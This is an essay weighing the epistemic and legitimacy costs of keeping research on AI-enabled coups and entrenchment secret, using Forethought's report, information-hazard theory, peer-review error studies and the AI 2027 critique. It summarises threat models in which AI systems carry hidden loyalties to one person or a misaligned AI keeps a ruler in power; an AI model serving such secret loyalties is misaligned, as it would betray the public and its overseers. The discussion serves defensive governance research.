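# The Costs of Secrecy in Research on AI-Enabled Entrenchment

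## Research on AI-enabled entrenchment and why some of it is withheld

AI-enabled entrenchment happens when a small group uses artificial intelligence to gain power over a society and make its hold very hard to reverse. The group could be a head of state and a few aides, the leadership of an AI company, a circle of officers or, in the extreme case, one person. Researchers who study the subject ask how this might happen, how likely it is, and which laws, technical checks and institutions would prevent it. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people in a handful of organisations are working to reduce the risk, and fewer still do so full time.

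A clear account of how someone might seize power with AI helps a legislature prevent it, but it may also help someone do it before the legislature acts. Some people in the field of AI-enabled entrenchment research therefore favour withholding, which means keeping research from the public by delaying it, redacting it, circulating it privately or never writing it down. Withholding also has drawbacks, and weighing them requires some understanding of what the research contains and why people withhold it.

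### What the research studies

The fullest public account is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research centre in Oxford, with Tom Davidson as lead author. It starts from the fact that even dictators have so far needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse, stall or inform. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely had one, because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If AI systems come to outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and then take over work in armies and ministries, rulers will depend less on people who can refuse.

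Forethought names three risk factors. The first is a workforce of AI systems personally loyal to an institution's leaders, which would carry out orders that human staff might have resisted. The second is hidden loyalty. Someone with control over a system's development, most likely a senior executive at an AI company, could make it secretly serve one person while it appears to serve everybody. Systems that help build their own successors could pass this loyalty on to them. The third is exclusive access. If only a few people can use the most capable systems, they have expertise that nobody else can match or check, even if no army or ministry has automated anything. The factors also reinforce one another, since a leader with exclusive access is better placed to plant a hidden loyalty that outside auditors lack the tools to find.

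The research covers keeping power as well as seizing it. Strikes and civil disobedience work because rulers need the people who take part in them. Forethought points out that a regime staffed by machines would not need them, and could eventually discard even the allies who brought it to power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who entrenches a regime with an automated army and police force, and considers companies and countries that turn a temporary technological lead into permanent dominance. 80,000 Hours observes that human dictators die, whereas a government run by AI systems might preserve one leader's values indefinitely.

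When Forethought published its report in April 2025, it described all of this as a future risk and said that every risk factor depended on capabilities well beyond those of the day. Later writers think part of that future has arrived. *The coup that arrived early* argues that the report's proposals assume time to prepare that may no longer exist. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* discusses Anthropic's decision to let selected organisations strengthen their defences before it deployed a model with much improved hacking abilities. The essay calls this a useful precedent but notes that it lets a handful of private actors decide who may prepare, which is a mild and well-meant example of the exclusive-access problem.

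Much of the field's research would be of little use to someone planning a coup. Forethought recommends that AI companies write rules against helping with coups into the documents that govern their models' behaviour, that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, that militaries buy from several suppliers, and that companies share capable systems with many parties. The sensitive material is the reasoning that shows why those measures are necessary, which sets out who could do what, by which route, and where existing checks would fail.

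### The case for withholding

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), introduced the term for risks of harm that arise from spreading true information. Three of the kinds Bostrom distinguishes matter here. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without further help, such as building a bomb from a fission reaction. An attention hazard can arise even when everything relevant is already public, because someone who wishes to do harm faces an enormous number of possible methods and gains a great deal from learning which are promising.

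Research on entrenchment contains little hazardous data. Its hazards come mostly from its ideas and the attention it draws to them. Bostrom remarks that the better a community concentrates on its greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful its conclusions are to an adversary, which is uncomfortable for anyone who does defensive work. For example, a careful ranking of the ways a democracy could fall to its own AI systems is good research, but a would-be autocrat could use it to choose which to try.

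80,000 Hours lists three ways in which efforts to prevent AI-enabled power concentration could backfire:

- They could galvanise opposition to safeguards among those who stand to gain from concentrated power.
- They could give power-seeking people ideas, by producing and publicising information on how a small group might come to hold great power.
- They could set off a scramble, in which people who believe that everyone else is consolidating power try to get in first.

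Leaving out detail helps mainly against the risk of handing over ideas. The risks of opposition and a scramble both grow with the topic's prominence, so a vague paper that everybody reads could provoke them as readily as a detailed one. A scramble could even start from a mistaken belief about a rival's plans, which falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard because that covers only true information. To reduce these two risks, 80,000 Hours suggests calmer language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", which is advice about tone more than secrecy.

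Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine whether publishing AI research in general helps attackers or defenders more. They were prompted by the debate over GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI. In February 2019, the company declined to release the larger versions immediately because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually publish it after giving the maker time to fix it. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of the model and released it to show that holding it back was futile.

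Shevlane and Dafoe thought the analogy was weak and replaced it with a list of questions to check. The first set asks whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another, whether they can understand and use it, and how much else they would need. It also asks whether they could use a defensive finding to attack, for instance by studying a detector in order to evade it. The second set asks whether defenders already knew of the danger, how many more people would work on a solution once they heard of it, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe say the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but could not have found it alone.

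Software flaws are often easier to fix than weaknesses in social arrangements. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no patch can remove and few people would want to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

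Shevlane and Dafoe do not discuss entrenchment, but their framework, when applied to it, provides much of the case for withholding research. The weaknesses in question lie in chains of command, procurement rules, company boards and emergency powers. Repairing them takes legislation or negotiation, and the repairs would constrain some of the people who would have to agree to them. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. A reader with bad intentions would not have to wait for anyone's agreement before trying to exploit the weaknesses. Forethought also suspects that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they found themselves with a clear opening, and research that points out an opening would help them.

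Another reason to withhold some research is that publication cannot be undone. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well AI models resist attempts to talk them out of their safety training, describes treating each disclosure as permanent and judging it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. With entrenchment, the harm may be permanent too. A researcher can release a withheld paper later, but cannot undo the damage if a published one helps to install a lasting dictatorship. On this view, even a small chance of that outcome would justify losing a good deal of discussion.

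Researchers also can't justify publishing an idea by saying that somebody else will publish it soon. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that reasoning because every researcher could use it, and the field would then publish everything. They want each researcher to ask what the whole field should do, which leads naturally to a shared norm.

The same framework also supports arguments for publishing. The most likely plotters on Forethought's list are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, who have clever advisers and may work out the possibilities without published research. Legislators, judges and voters are less likely to have done so, so a warning would help them more. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, which weakens the point about plotters but not the point about warning others. Their framework also leaves out all benefits of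 publication unrelated to security, including scientific progress and civilian control over science, and they say it should be only one input to a decision about publishing.

Forethought's plan for prevention also depends on publicity. It hopes that people, including powerful ones, will agree now, before they know who will be in a position to seize power, that nobody should, and will later hold one another to that agreement. Such an agreement is hard to build around arguments that most of the parties have never seen. Attempts to suppress an idea can also backfire. Bostrom notes that an adversary who learns of a concealed idea may infer that it is valuable, and recalls that *Spycatcher*, which he considers dull, became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it.

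Calling a piece of work an information hazard does not settle what to do with it. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* stresses that the term refers to a risk of harm. The harm may never occur, and the work may be worth sharing even if it does.

### Forms of withholding

Delay is the mildest form of withholding. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* leaves out the scores of individual systems in one category, child sexual exploitation. Child-safety experts had advised that the scores would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse, and later releases are expected to include them. If they do, the public will have lost only time, but AI changes so quickly that a paper delayed by a year may no longer be useful.

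Redaction means releasing a work with parts removed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, describes limits on redaction. Under these limits, a company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. When a redaction is marked, readers at least know that something is missing and roughly where.

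In private circulation, a complete work is shared only with chosen people. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news so that others could study the threat, published the code immediately. For some months, however, the team gave the larger model's weights (the trained numbers that make it run) only to researchers who asked by email. This was a mild form of private circulation, since anyone could learn that the weights existed and whom to ask. When a memo passes among a dozen friends, an outsider has no way to learn that it exists or whom to ask for it.

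Not writing an analysis down goes further than withholding it, because there is no document to request or leak. 80,000 Hours advises people to focus on work that power-seekers would find hard to misuse, such as transparency measures and audits, and contrasts this with detailed threat modelling, the step-by-step analysis of how an attack would proceed. A researcher who follows this advice may understand a route to power well enough to design an audit against it but never write that route down, so colleagues see the audit without the analysis behind it.

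The most extreme form of withholding is deciding not to do the research at all. Bostrom gives the example of the United States, which might refrain from pushing the development of electromagnetic-pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies on electronics more than its adversaries do and would suffer most once they copied the invention. The closest parallel in research on AI-enabled entrenchment is a remark by 80,000 Hours that people who doubt their judgement on such matters should probably work on something else. A decision not to do research is the hardest to revisit, because nobody gains the knowledge that would show whether it was right.

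### Secrecy of other kinds

If anything governs these choices, it is usually a secrecy norm, a shared expectation, without legal force, that certain work will stay out of public view. It differs from classification, under which a state restricts information by law and can punish those who disclose it, and from trade secrecy, which firms use to stay ahead of competitors. Bostrom lists the means firms use, including non-disclosure agreements and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. Both classification and trade secrecy come with documents, such as a classification marking or a contract, from which an employee can learn the rule and an outsider can learn whom to challenge. A secrecy norm may be unwritten, and people who want to contest it may struggle to find anyone who issued it. Those who break it risk disapproval rather than prosecution.

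People who worry about entrenchment mostly oppose a different kind of secrecy, in which AI companies and governments withhold information about their own systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson called an AI company's degree of transparency a big risk factor and said that power grabs become much less likely if the company publishes its best analyses of its systems' dangers. Forethought asks companies to disclose what their systems can do, who uses them and with how much computing power. This view is consistent with withholding some research, because the public can learn from company disclosures what powerful people are doing, whereas anyone, including powerful people, can learn from a published threat model what the powerful could do. In practice, the two kinds of information are harder to separate. Forethought itself accepts redacted disclosure where full publication would endanger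 national security, enable misuse or expose intellectual property, and a company researcher who found a serious weakness in the company's controls would have both kinds of information in the same file.

### What is known about practice

The field's most prominent work is public. Forethought published its report in full after comments from 38 named people and what it describes as many other reviewers. The report includes a section on concrete paths to a coup and several short fictional scenarios, which are about an imaginary official or executive and give no technical instructions. Davidson has since described the threat models at length on a podcast. 80,000 Hours warns about giving people ideas, but its own guide sets out several routes to concentrated power and adds a scenario with invented companies. In the public comments on *AI-enabled coups*, a post announcing the report, one reader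 disputed the claim that the work is worth doing even if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, arguing that a human takeover might prevent an AI one.

There is also evidence of restraint, mostly in the form of advice. 80,000 Hours prefers work that is hard to misuse. In the online discussion of a technical research agenda on secret loyalties, a commenter writing as one of the agenda's authors thought it necessary to build prototype models with such loyalties, so that defences could mature before real attacks came. The commenter proposed publishing studies of those models but not the method of constructing them. Opinion in the wider study of AI risk leans the same way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) records support among workshop participants for sharing general insights broadly and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies.

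How much work on entrenchment remains unpublished is unknown. It could be a large part of the field, or only a few redacted paragraphs and some cautious conversations. None of these sources gives a count, and advice to withhold work isn't evidence of how many people follow it. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public round of grants for the problem, worth $4 million, and said that more funding was available privately. Funding is a poor guide to how much is withheld, however, because a private grant can pay for a public paper. The published record doesn't help either, because outsiders can't distinguish a paper that someone decided not to write from one that nobody thought of. An inventory of titles might help, but a list of ideas that specialists consider too dangerous to publish would itself be an attention hazard.

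### Two kinds of cost

Withholding research has two kinds of cost. An epistemic cost makes a field's beliefs less accurate, complete or well tested. A legitimacy cost makes decisions less justified to the people they affect, or less accepted by them. Either can occur without the other. A small group might reach correct conclusions in private about how to protect a democracy, yet have no good answer when citizens ask who authorised the group to decide. An open and accountable process might still reach a wrong conclusion.

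Secrecy may harm the field in four ways. Errors may survive in work that few people can read. People who answer to nobody may decide what is dangerous, which would make those decisions less legitimate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for information hazards without a procedure behind it could become a cover for selective opacity. Outsiders may suspect that the secrecy protects particular people, especially because the field studies small groups that escape scrutiny. Newcomers and critics may stay away or never learn that there is a field to join, leaving it with less knowledge and a weaker claim to speak for anyone else.

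## How withheld work escapes correction

A researcher who withholds a paper on entrenchment keeps it from people who might misuse it, and also from people who might have found its mistakes. The argument that this harms the field has four steps:

1. Research on entrenchment contains errors.
2. Readers other than the author find many of them.
3. Withholding removes readers, especially those who think differently from the author.
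4. More errors therefore survive, and some reach the governments and companies that act on the research.

The research almost certainly contains errors, since the field is young and forecasts events that have never happened. Work on a related question, how soon AI will reach various levels of ability, shows how large such errors can be. In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), the forecasting group AI Futures Project describes an earlier model by Davidson, later the lead author of the Forethought report. Some of its key parameters were so far off that correcting them moved the median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030.

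Withholding a paper affects who reads it as well as how many people do. An author who fears misuse will show a draft to people they trust, who are likely to be colleagues with similar training and worries. These colleagues can catch a slip in the reasoning, but they may share an assumption that an army officer or a constitutional lawyer would have questioned.

Errors in withheld work do damage only if somebody uses the work. For example, a memo sent privately to a minister's adviser can shape a law before any outsider has read it.

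The likelihood of error also affects how dangerous publication is. In an online debate about whether AI safety researchers should keep their reasons for expecting advanced AI to themselves, one participant argued that the more likely the reasoning is to be wrong, the less anyone can gain by misusing it. An opponent agreed but still thought private discussion was often better, since it at least gives colleagues a chance to report that an idea has already failed. The first argument is weaker for research on entrenchment, because a paper could badly misjudge how likely a coup is and still describe a method that would work.

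### Longino's conditions for effective criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), explains why it matters that critics hold different assumptions from the author. Data alone never determine which theory is right, because a theory always goes beyond the observations that support it. Background assumptions connect the two, and people with different assumptions can take the same data as evidence for different hypotheses. For example, the rarity of coups in mature democracies supports Forethought's concern about automated armies only if we assume that soldiers' loyalty prevented them, rather than something else about rich and stable countries. Critics who share an assumption like this with the author may not notice that they are making it.

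Longino's remedy is criticism from people with other points of view, under four conditions. The community must have publicly recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods and reasoning. Its beliefs must change over time in response to criticism; merely tolerating dissent is not enough. It must have public standards that critics can appeal to. Its members must have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from dialogue among all relevant perspectives and not from power or the exclusion of dissenters. This does not mean that everyone deserves an equal say on every matter regardless of training, and Rolin (2021) notes that Longino calls the condition "tempered" equality in a later book.

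A withheld paper fails the first condition outright. Its author can still act on criticism from friends, but nobody else can check whether that happened. Public standards are little help to a critic who has no text to apply them to. The fourth condition is harder to judge, because Longino warns against excluding points of view *arbitrarily*, and someone who withholds a detailed coup plan from strangers has a reason. That reason may answer a charge of unfairness, but the author still misses whatever those strangers would have noticed.

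### How many errors survive

In a simple model, each reader independently has a probability *p* of catching a given error, so the chance that all *n* readers miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.3, an error has a 34% chance of surviving three readers and a 0.08% chance of surviving twenty.

If 40% of the errors are invisible to everyone with the author's background, twenty readers of that background would catch nearly all of the visible errors and none of the others. Adding five outsiders who can see the hidden errors, each with the same 30% chance of catching one, would leave 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the hidden errors uncaught. The share of all errors left uncaught would fall from about 40% to about 7%. The 40% figure is invented, but any sizeable blind spot has a similar effect.

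| Readers | Errors surviving if everyone can see every error | Errors surviving if 40% are invisible to insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 insiders | 34% | 61% |
| 20 insiders | 0.08% | 40% |
| 20 insiders and 5 outsiders | 0.01% | 7% |

On these assumptions, five outsiders remove more errors than the seventeen insiders added between the first and second rows. If withholding mainly excludes outsiders, having many trusted reviewers will not make up for their absence.

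Experiments with planted errors suggest that 0.3 is a reasonable value for a reviewer who has agreed to read a paper carefully. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%. Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a medical journal had accepted. They approached 420 reviewers, and the 221 who sent a report mentioned an average of two weaknesses, or 25%.

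Making individual readers better at finding errors is hard. Godlee and colleagues found that reviewers did no better when they had to sign their reports or when they didn't know who had written the paper. Schroter and colleagues found that training reviewers had only a small effect. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may improve error detection slightly. A field with few readers therefore can't expect to make up for the shortage by training the ones it has.

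These reviewers were reading medical research, where many of the common faults are well known, but research on coups has no comparable list of faults. Schroter and colleagues also warn that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. In research on entrenchment, these would include mistakes about how a ministry or an army actually works.

Assuming independence overstates how many errors readers catch, because some errors are harder to find than others. Among reviewers who recommended rejecting the *BMJ* papers, over 60% noticed that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, which was the error reviewers caught most often. Since the average was about 30%, they must have caught some of the other errors far less often. Suppose half of the errors are easy, and each reader has a 55% chance of catching any one of them, while the other half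 are hard, and the chance is 5%. The average is still 30%, but twenty readers would together miss about 18% of the errors instead of 0.08%.

Reviewers also differ in how many errors they catch. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers, reports that the standard deviation around the *BMJ* average of 2.58 was 1.9. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same chance of catching each error. An author who knows which readers are good can therefore get better criticism than an average reviewer would give. This is part of the appeal of closed review, in which selected readers criticise a work they are not allowed to share.

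Overlap in the errors readers miss is easiest to measure in AI systems, because a researcher can give many of them the same paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and compared how many of them eleven systems caught. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all eleven together caught 93. If the systems had missed errors independently, their individual scores imply that all of them would have missed about one error in 6,500, but they all missed seven in 100. Some overlap was to be expected, since several of the systems were the same model on different settings.

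All seven of those errors were omissions. In one paper, for instance, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. An analysis of how a government might fall could also be wrong because it leaves out an existing safeguard or a group that would resist. Litvak did not check every planted error by hand and did not count false alarms, so the scores are approximate.

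Better models do not necessarily reduce the overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of test results and 60% in another, at least about double the baseline rates. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. The choice of model can still matter a great deal. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in thirty papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and three leading models given identical instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share they detected. Giving a commercial model a sensitive draft on entrenchment also usually means sending it to an AI company, and Forethought counts the leaders of such companies among the most likely plotters.

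The model also often overstates the benefit of publication. Most people who open a public report are not reviewing it. If a casual reader has a 1% chance of noticing an error and mentioning it, slightly more than a hundred such readers are needed to match three reviewers who each have a 30% chance. The authors must then act on the criticism they receive, and this condition of Longino's is as hard to meet in public as in private. If they accept only half of the valid criticisms, about half of the errors remain, no matter how many people read the work.

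### What critics of the published work found

Readers' public comments on the Forethought report and the 80,000 Hours guide show what each gained from being published.

The most substantial exchange followed the objection that a human takeover might prevent a worse one by AI. One defender of the report conceded that its claim had assumed that work against human takeovers leaves the risk of AI takeover unchanged. The defender agreed that measures which reduce one risk by raising the other call for great caution, but denied that most measures would do so. Another reader doubted that a coup in a single country would end reckless competition between countries, and suggested that a misaligned AI could keep a human ruler in place for as long as the ruler was useful, in which case the human takeover would not have prevented an AI takeover. A participant who had partly agreed with the objection accepted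 that it is much weaker if the international race is close. The disputed sentence remained in the post.

Another reader asked why companies need "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals, and suggested never making one. The reader argued that a model that kept some sense of its proper purpose would resist an employee who tried to turn it to their own ends. The reply called this plausible and added that a company could adapt a model for a particular test and delete it afterwards. On a different forum, a reader was less worried about a coup than about people outside the country that controls the most powerful AI, who would have no say over it even if that country remained a democracy. Longino's account would predict such a comment, because it challenges the report's choice of the single country as the thing to protect.

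Comments on the 80,000 Hours guide had less substance. One reader complained that its list of solutions left out a ban on superintelligent AI until people know how to use it well. Others mostly thanked the author. One invited people with plans in the area to apply for funding, and another answered the author's request for existing research with what seems to be a joke.

These discussions produced a conceded assumption, a possible safeguard and a missing policy option. None of these is known to have changed the text of either work, and none exposed a clear factual mistake. Perhaps the people who read the drafts had already found the serious errors, or perhaps forum readers, many of whom share the authors' outlook, missed the same things as the earlier reviewers. The circle is small, and the 80,000 Hours guide thanks nine people for their help, including Davidson.

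### The AI 2027 timelines model

Public criticism had a much larger effect on a forecast from the same wider community. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It also published a model, with its code, to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended a trend in AI systems' "time horizons", which measure how long the tasks they can complete would take a person.

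The project reported that "hundreds" of people had privately reviewed the text, although some saw only parts. One forum commenter recalled that drafts had circulated widely, with much attention to technical disagreements. In June, titotal (2025) published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which identified problems that remained after this review. The pseudonymous critic is a computational physicist who claims some familiarity with AI but no expertise.

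One problem concerned the shape of a curve. In roughly 40% to 45% of the simulations, the time horizon first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user had already changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely arrival date was still in 2026, though its median was 2035. The AI Futures Project disagreed that this discredits the curve. It replied that anyone who assumes a much lower starting horizon should also assume a slower first doubling, and that the project itself should have given accelerating growth more weight.

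The other problem was a bug, and nobody disputed it. The model assumed that AI was already multiplying the speed of AI research by about 1.1, and that the multiplier would reach 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrived. Halfway between the two, the code used their geometric mean, 3.06. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, had meant to average only the gains above 1 this way, which gives a multiplier of 1.87. As a result, the code made AI progress speed up too early. titotal had noticed that when the model ran backwards in time, the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean that AI had once slowed researchers down.

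According to the *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing this bug alone delayed the median arrival date by nine months. The project made other corrections prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of its own. Together, the corrections moved this version's median, using Lifland's estimates, from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. These changes apply to one model's forecast and do not establish when such systems will arrive.

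The project rejected most of titotal's other criticisms, but it paid both critics $500 and changed much of its text. It dropped one argument for accelerating growth and added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. It also revised a widely shared graph after titotal pointed out that the curve did not come from the model. Two of the authors first replied that the critique would not significantly move their overall median, but later edited the reply to say it plausibly would.

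Another forecaster, commenting on the critique, admitted that their own published forecast had also allowed too little uncertainty about the shape of the curve. The error-survival model leaves out this benefit of publication to other people's work because it counts only the errors in a single paper.

The case also shows how much one reader can miss. The person who wrote *The practical value of flawed models* had looked through the code before titotal did, and distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero. Even so, this reader missed the full extent of the curve's oddities and a number of other problems that titotal later described.

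Publication alone doesn't explain why public readers succeeded where hundreds of private ones had failed. Many of the private readers probably concentrated on the story and never ran the code. titotal had also intended to ignore the project, and examined it only because it kept spreading, with almost a million visitors to the website within weeks. Few published papers attract that much attention. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, remarks that the way to get a critique of this quality is to publish a wrong answer at length and then listen. Part of the debate was about manners, and the same article has a section on discourse that discusses titotal's use of the word "bad" in the critique's title.

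### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In the case of Iraq's aluminium tubes, experts recognised a probable error, but government secrecy kept them from arguing about it in public. American intelligence agencies learned in early 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, according to a New York Times investigation. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Nuclear experts at the US Energy Department's laboratories and the International Atomic Energy Agency disagreed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). They thought the tubes were more likely for short-range rockets, which Iraq had openly declared it was building.

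The experts were right that the tubes were for rockets. Both sides were looking at the same tubes, but they disagreed partly about whether such tubes were suitable for rockets at all. The case therefore fits Longino's account of how assumptions connect evidence to a conclusion.

The government set out its view in a classified intelligence estimate in 2002. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that officials cited the centrifuge claim before the war and played down dissent from the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau. The laboratory experts could not lawfully publish the classified details that supported their objections. An independent engineer who heard the claim on the news could not examine the analysis behind it.

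Secrecy was not the only failure and may not have been the main one. People with access to the classified material could have acted on the dissent within the government. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, blamed poor analysis, including a failure to do proper technical work informed by thorough knowledge of the relevant weapons (finding reproduced by OnTheIssues, 2005). The commission found no evidence that policymakers had pressured analysts, but the Arms Control Association notes that it did find an environment that discouraged scepticism. One Energy Department analyst told the commission that the department had supported the estimate's wider judgement, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because it did not want to say otherwise before the war.

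The CIA had also asked for a second opinion from a "red team" of Oak Ridge National Laboratory specialists who had built centrifuges themselves, according to a book passage reproduced by National Review. They judged the tubes better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. They could assess how a tube would perform in a centrifuge, but they presumably knew less about what Iraq's rocket engineers needed. More centrifuge builders would probably not have helped, which is the problem the invented 40% blind spot was meant to illustrate.

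The cases of the tubes and *AI 2027* differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of secrecy. Nobody had to use the *AI 2027* model to decide whether to go to war, and its authors had offered to pay people who found mistakes. A public argument about the tubes might have changed nothing, or most of the participants might have been confident people who knew little about metallurgy.

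A stranger working in their spare time published a detailed critique of *AI 2027* within three months of its release. By contrast, the commission's report on Iraq came in March 2005, two years after the invasion, and its staff had to review thousands of pages of documents and interview hundreds of current and former officials. They could do so because the government had kept records and a president had authorised the inquiry. Research withheld under an informal secrecy norm may leave no such records, and no outside body has a standing right to ask for them.

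## Whether private review can replace public criticism

A researcher who withholds a paper can ask a trusted group to criticize it. The group could include an army officer and a constitutional lawyer as well as colleagues, and it could read the whole analysis. Its members might speak more frankly than public critics do, since nobody will quote them. If they find as many errors as the public would, withholding the paper does little harm to its accuracy.

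### Secrecy that helps briefly and harms later

In *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay about military technology in a long peacetime rivalry, Kantrowitz (1989) argued that secrecy can work for a short time but does growing harm. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, people fight over cherished errors at meetings and in journals, where outsiders can judge the dispute. Kantrowitz thought that in a secret project the fight almost always turns into a political battle that the stronger side wins, even when both sides argue in technical language.

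In research on entrenchment, a cherished error might be a mistake in the threat model that persuaded a donor to fund an institute. Several private reviewers could notice the mistake without any of them pressing the point, and the error-survival model would still count it as caught.

Kantrowitz expected the harm from secrecy to grow as people learn from one another that it can hide waste and advance careers. This abuse takes time to spread. An organisation founded in an emergency, such as the scientific organisations of the Second World War, recruits people with the norms of open science, who may not tolerate it. The essay does not estimate how long it takes for the abuse to spread.

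The paper's cleverest argument responds to Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), who had objected to open research in cryptography. Inman feared that a handful of mathematicians with no access to the agency's secrets would show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz pointed out that this assumes foreign agencies, working in secret, would miss what a small open group could find. If so, the NSA, which also works in secret, might be missing things too.

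A sympathetic reviewer on an online forum thought the essay's argument sounded convincing but was unsure whether its main claim was true, because the essay gives few examples and cites even fewer sources. The reviewer also wondered why private companies, which develop most products in secret, do not decay in the same way. Perhaps competition removes the badly run ones, or their secrets do not last as long.

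One commenter accepted that secrecy encourages bad reasoning and corruption but saw no sign that the harm grows over time. The NSA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did not seem dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s, although the commenter admitted that bigger budgets could have hidden a decline. A large enough benefit can justify a constant harm indefinitely, but if the harm keeps growing, every secret project should have an end date. The reviewer agreed that whether the harm grows was probably the main uncertainty.

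The commenters could not use results to settle whether private review can replace public criticism, because they disagreed about what the results were. One believed the NSA was roughly 30 years ahead of public cryptography, and another offered to bet 15 to 1 against that.

Another participant, a former schoolteacher, had seen that teachers working unobserved could ignore pointless rules and do what they thought best for their pupils, but could also be lazy and mark too generously.

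### When secret teams did well

*Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) offers an explanation for why some secret teams have produced remarkable inventions. It models a government researcher with a risky idea and a manager who would have to approve it. In an open organisation, the researcher cannot run even a pilot study without the manager's knowledge, and the manager refuses to approve a strange or controversial one because that means taking the blame if it goes wrong. In a secretive organisation, the researcher can run the pilot quietly, take most of the blame if it fails, and go to the manager only if the results are good.

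This can happen even when the two people want exactly the same things. Take some invented numbers. A pilot costs whoever authorises it 1 unit of political trouble and has a 20% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds and the project goes ahead, each person gains 10, but the person who approves the project pays 6. Anyone who did not make a given decision bears a quarter of its cost. Their expected gains from the pilot are then:

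| | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Manager who approves the pilot | 0.2 × (10 − 6) − 1 | −0.2 |
| Researcher who runs it secretly | 0.2 × (10 − 1.5) − 1 | 0.7 |
| Manager who never asks | 0.2 × (10 − 6) − 0.25 | 0.55 |

The manager would refuse permission for the pilot if asked, but gains if it goes ahead without anyone asking. Joseph and Poznansky show that such a manager may choose not to monitor the researcher, even when monitoring is free and perfect.

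Joseph and Poznansky's successful example is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. The project began in the Air Force, whose secretary, Donald Quarles, barred anyone from building even a mock-up without his approval. Staff then planned to announce the project's cancellation and restart it covertly under the CIA. Secrecy may not fully explain the success, because the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and changed officials' minds about satellites. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as effectively a separate case.

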